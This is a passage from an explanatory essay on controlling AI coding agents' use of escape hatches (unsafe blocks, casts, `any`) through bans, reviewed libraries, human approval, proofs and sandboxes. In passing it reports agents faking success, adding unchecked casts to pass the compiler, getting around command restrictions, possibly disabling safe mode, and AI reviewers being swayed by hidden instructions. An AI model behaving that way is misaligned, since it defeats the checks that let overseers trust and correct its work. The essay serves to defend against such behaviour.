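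Most damage may come from agents doing normal tasks rather than from attacks. *What Breaks When LLMs Code?* (2026) analysed 547 confirmed safety failures that users of coding agents had reported on GitHub. The most serious ones happened during normal tasks, when agents misread instructions, misunderstood their environment, or tried to look successful instead of doing the work correctly. Public bug reports probably miss successful attacks that nobody noticed, so the study is weak evidence about how common attacks are.

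Even an honest agent may deliberately add an unchecked cast to get its code to compile, which is a reason to restrict escape hatches. *Concepts for Securing Agentic AI Coding and the Terok Environment* (2026) also mentions reports of agents getting around restrictions on the commands they could use.

How much to distrust an agent depends on what it reads and what its code can access. An agent that summarises strangers' documents and has access to private files should be treated as hostile. One that translates a company's own C code, without access to the internet or secrets, gives an attacker fewer opportunities.

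### An agent that approves its own code

The fourth premise is the hardest to dispute, and safe mode already bars agents from using `@assumeSafe`. But an agent that can change the compiler's settings could turn safe mode off, so the operator has to keep those settings where the agent cannot edit them.

*IDEAS for TRACTOR* (Arvinte and Cornelius, 2026) describes Intel's tool for translating C to Rust. The tool itself, not the model, puts the line forbidding unsafe code at the top of each translated module. The model returns pieces of code and cannot run them or choose where they go.

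A second AI system can review code somewhat independently. Each of Bun's reviewers saw only the changed code, not the author's reasoning, and was told to assume the code was wrong. One caught code that gave a C library memory to free later but let Rust free it immediately. The code compiled, but the library would have used the freed memory and then freed it again.

Bun's authors and reviewers were all copies of Claude, though, so they may have had the same blind spots, and instructions hidden in the code could have influenced both. *Concepts for Securing Agentic AI Coding and the Terok Environment* cites a warning that supervising agents can also be attacked. An AI review helps find mistakes, but it is weak grounds for a trust marker if the author may be hostile.

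### How often AI-written code contains hatches

The clearest comparison with human programmers comes from TypeScript, a version of JavaScript with types. Its `any` type turns off the compiler's checks on how a program uses a value. *Mining Type Constructs Using Patterns in AI-Generated Code* (Lee, Hassan and Hindle, 2026) compared 545 pull requests from agents with 269 from people, all of which changed types. Agents added `any` nine times as often as people, with an average of 2.16 additions per pull request compared with 0.24. Agents also more often used type assertions, which resemble unchecked casts, and a marker asserting that a value is not null.

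The gap may overstate the difference in habits. The figures are per pull request, not per line, and the agents may have had different or larger tasks. The agents also used about twice as many kinds of advanced type features, including legitimate ones. Cursor added about 2.5 uses of `any` for each one it removed, while GitHub Copilot removed more than it added.

Projects accepted 46% of the agents' pull requests and 25% of the people's. They rejected only 2.6% of the people's pull requests, so nearly three quarters had no recorded decision. The acceptance rates are therefore weak evidence of what reviewers thought of the code, including the extra hatches.

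In Rust, the share of unsafe code depends heavily on the task. *AdaTrans* (2026) and *Dependency-Guided Repository-Level C-to-Rust Translation with Reinforcement Alignment* (2026) measured it in AI translations of C programs. The best available comparison for human code is rough. It comes from a blog post, *The unreasonable effectiveness of LLMs for auditing Rust code*, which describes its author's 2020 scan of Rust's public repository. The scan classed 95% of the code as safe.

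| Rust code | Share that is unsafe |
|---|---|
| AI translations in *AdaTrans* | Less than 0.1% of lines |
| Output of c2rust, a rule-based translator, on the same task | 98% of lines |
| AI translations in *Dependency-Guided Repository-Level C-to-Rust Translation with Reinforcement Alignment* | Below 3% of lines on two of three benchmarks |
| Bun, translated from Zig by AI | About 4% of lines |
| Public Rust packages, 2020 | About 5% of code |

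Agents therefore don't seem to use `unsafe` more than people do, though these sources did not all count it the same way. Bun's share is higher than the other AI translations', probably because it has to work with a JavaScript engine and other libraries in C and C++. In Bun, 78% of the unsafe blocks are a single line that handles a pointer from C++ or calls a C library.

TypeScript and Rust have no effect types. The figures show how readily agents override a type checker, but not how often they would hide an effect in Haskell or Scala.

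### What a ban leaves in place

Banning escape hatches in agents' code makes the correctness of the trusted libraries more important. If agents can open files only through one library, a mistake in that library affects every agent that uses it. Safe code can trigger such mistakes, as the AI audits of Rust packages showed.

But a library changes less often than agents' code, so one careful review can protect many programs. Christoph Kern, a security engineer at Google, has long argued for a similar approach for human programmers, called safe coding. An organisation provides interfaces that make a dangerous mistake difficult or impossible, instead of expecting every programmer to avoid it. For example, a database library can accept only queries whose text comes from the program itself, so that a website visitor cannot insert commands. Specialists review the few places that need an exception.

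Odersky and colleagues describe safe coding as similar to their own approach but less ambitious, and say that organisations with many programmers have used it successfully. *Human-Certified Module Repositories for the AI Age* (2026) proposes collections of human-certified modules for AI systems to build on. It also describes strict compilers as a valuable filter for AI-written code, because a type error stops a faulty program before it runs. An unchecked cast bypasses that filter at the point where the agent had trouble passing it.

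A ban on escape hatches also leaves open soundness bugs and routes outside the language. A hostile author would look for both, so anyone who accepts the third premise should add a sandbox as a second barrier.

### Whether models can prove unsafe code correct

If a computer could check a proof for each hatch, who wrote the code would matter much less. Until recently, such proofs took experts hours or days to write. In *Harnessing Code Agents for Automatic Software Verification*, Kan, Kan and Ertel (2026) tested whether Claude Opus 4.7 could write them in Iris, the logic used for RustBelt's proof.

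For each lemma, or intermediate theorem, the process worked like this:

1. The agent read the source file and wrote a complete proof for the proof assistant Coq.
2. A separate program rejected any edit that assumed the result, left a gap, or imported new modules.
3. Coq checked the proof, and the program confirmed that the agent had not changed or removed the lemma.
4. If a check failed, the agent received the error and tried again, up to 30 times.

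The agent proved all 217 lemmas about Rust library types such as `Arc`, `Mutex` and `RefCell`, as well as 4,257 lemmas in Iris itself. Most earlier AI systems had proved between 12% and 48% of the theorems they attempted, on mostly easier benchmarks.

These results show that a model can now write very difficult proofs about unsafe code. But people had already stated the lemmas, arranged them so that each built on earlier ones, and proved them. Some of those proofs may have been in the model's training data. Proving a new unsafe function correct also requires a specification of what the function needs from its callers and what it guarantees in return.

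*KaPilot* (Wang, Ling and colleagues, 2026) used AI to write specifications for the checking tool Kani. The AI worked from each function's documentation, because a specification based on faulty code might simply describe the fault. It produced specifications that passed Kani's checks for 89% of 54 unsafe functions that already had human specifications, and for 71% of 70 functions that had none. In the first group, 57% of the AI's specifications were at least as strong as the human ones.

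A specification can pass and still be useless. If it requires a number to be both above 10 and below 5, no input qualifies, and Kani has nothing to check. KaPilot looks for such contradictions, but a weak specification can be harder to notice. Kani's usual limits also apply. For one function in the paper that measures text, Kani checks every possible array of 32 bytes but nothing longer.

Results on whole projects are more modest. *KVerus* (2026) reports a 51% success rate for AI-written proofs in large Rust projects. The successes include proofs for 23 previously unverified functions in an operating system's memory manager.

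The campaign to verify Rust's standard library is far from complete. According to the Rust Foundation's *How the Rust Standard Library Verification Contest Scaled Past Manual Proof Engineering* (2026), an automatic tool prepared checks for 16,748 cases, and 11,970 passed. But contributors have verified only 989 of the library's roughly 34,000 functions against full specifications. The tool skipped more than 9,600 generic functions, which work with many types, and nobody has yet completed the challenges on concurrent code. Even the campaign's proof for linked lists omits some of Rust's rules about mutable references, according to *Verifying the Rust Standard Library* (2026).

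A proof of memory safety is also not enough to protect a capability, because code can forge a `FilePermission` without undefined behaviour. The specification would have to include encapsulation. For now, requiring a proof for each escape hatch is realistic for small, well-specified libraries but not for most programs.

### Five policies

The operator of an agent could choose among these policies:

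- **Total ban:** neither the agent's code nor the libraries it uses may contain hatches, apart from the language's approved standard library.
- **Ban plus reviewed libraries:** the agent cannot write hatches, but it can call libraries that use them if someone has reviewed those libraries.
- **Human approval:** the agent may propose a hatch, and a person accepts or rejects each one.
- **Machine-checked proof:** the agent may use a hatch if a computer has checked a proof that the use is safe.
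- **Sandbox:** the agent may use any hatch, but the operating system or a WebAssembly host limits what the program can reach.

Odersky's group favours the second policy. Scala's reference page describes escape hatches as essential in some situations but says they should not be available to untrusted code that does not pass review. The page allows an author to justify `@assumeSafe` by hand or with a machine-checked proof, so the fourth policy can support the second.

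Advocates of sandboxing, including several participants in the debate over Safe Haskell, prefer a barrier that works for any language and does not depend on the type checker. Sumner said the work on Bun needed stronger isolation than requests could provide, so he limited the memory and processor time that its tests could use and separated their processes from others. Zhao and colleagues object that a sandbox does not check a whole piece of code before running it. If the sandbox blocks the third of four steps, the first two have already happened, which may leave files or accounts in an inconsistent state.

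The policies give different results for three common tasks:

| Policy | Summarising private files | Binding a C library | Porting C to Rust |
|---|---|---|---|
| Total ban | Cannot both open the files and keep them secret | Impossible | Possible if no C code has to call the result |
| Ban plus reviewed libraries | Works well | Agent can write only the code that uses the binding | Works if someone reviews the connections to C |
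| Human approval | Adds risk without a benefit | Practical for small libraries | Too slow for large programs |
| Machine-checked proof | Needs a proof of secrecy | Covers the Rust side only | Practical for selected functions |
| Sandbox | Cannot stop leaks through permitted connections | Limits the damage | Protects only while the sandbox is in use |

### Summarising private files

Suppose an agent running on a cloud-hosted model must summarise private contracts without revealing them to that model. The agent doesn't need to write an escape hatch itself, but it needs a library that opens the files and keeps their contents in a wrapper such as `Classified`. In Scala, a library that opens files through Java's usual functions needs a trust marker, so a ban on all escape hatches would exclude it. The application could pass the contracts in as ordinary strings, but then the types would not protect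 them.

With a reviewed library, the agent can do the whole task in safe code, and TACIT's tests found no leaks. The restrictions also add little time. In the customer-service tests, agents had to rewrite 0.3% to 7.9% of their code snippets after a compiler error, depending on the model and task, and usually fixed them in one or two attempts.

Human approval would make this task less safe, because one mistaken approval of a cast could expose a contract. Odersky and colleagues warn that people who are frequently asked for confirmation tend to stop reading the requests. A proof would have to show that the hatch reveals nothing about the contracts, which is a stronger property than memory safety.

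A sandbox can keep the agent away from other files, but it cannot stop the agent from sending the contracts to its cloud-hosted model. Cutting off that model would prevent the leak but require the operator to run the whole agent on a local model.

### Binding a C library

A binding lets Rust programs call a C library. Writing one requires foreign calls, so a total ban rules it out. Under the second policy, a person would have to write and review the binding, and the agent could write only the code that uses it.

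Human approval suits a small binding to a C library. An agent can write the unsafe blocks, and tools can check part of the work before a person reviews it. In Intel's translator, for example, the tool bindgen generates the type signature of each function that C code will call. The model fills in only the function's body, and the translator rejects the result if the signature differs by even one byte. The reviewer still has to read the C library's documentation to check details such as which side must free each piece of memory.

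A formal proof can show that the Rust code always passes a valid array and the right length to a C function, but someone has to assume or separately prove that the function stays inside that array. Compiling a large or unreliable C library to WebAssembly limits the harm if that assumption is wrong, but it does not correct a false type in the binding.

### Porting a C program to Rust

Porting needs fewer escape hatches than one might expect. Arvinte and Cornelius used their translator on a command-line program based on libgit2, a C library for Git. Claude Opus 4.6 translated about 112,000 lines of C into about 116,000 lines of Rust with no unsafe blocks, for roughly $2,500. Every piece of code compiled within five attempts.

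The result was memory-safe, but it did not work properly. Some commands crashed immediately, and the model had left several file operations unfinished. A developer and another AI agent needed eight hours and about $6.50 to get the program through its benchmark. Because the ban had kept out memory errors, the remaining errors were less dangerous, but only tests could show whether the program worked. When Claude Sonnet 4.6 received test results while translating 80 smaller C projects, its translations of 75 of them passed every test.

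A total ban is impractical when existing C programs must call the new code. Intel's translator therefore forbids `unsafe` in the translated core but allows it in a separate layer of wrappers, which developers can remove once they have ported everything. For Bun, which will keep its C++ engine, the audit estimated that about 9,300 unsafe blocks could become safe code and about 4,000 would have to stay. At five minutes each, reviewing those 4,000 would still take one person more than eight weeks. The audit also found functions that Rust treats as safe but that can cause undefined behaviour, and made fixing them the first step.

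The number of unsafe blocks is a poor measure of a port's progress, just as it is a poor way to compare two libraries. *From C to Idiomatic Rust* (2026) describes an AI-assisted port of 12,500 lines of C that took 37 hours of developers' time, and the paper's safety score excludes the number of unsafe blocks. Proofs could help most with the blocks that remain after developers remove the unnecessary ones, starting with those that many safe functions depend on.

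A sandbox is useful during the port, when an agent runs unfinished code and tests. Arvinte and Cornelius ran their test-writing agent in an isolated environment where it could see only one project and had no administrator rights. But people will run the finished program on their own computers, often without a sandbox. Any unsafe block the agent got wrong will have access to whatever those users' programs can reach.
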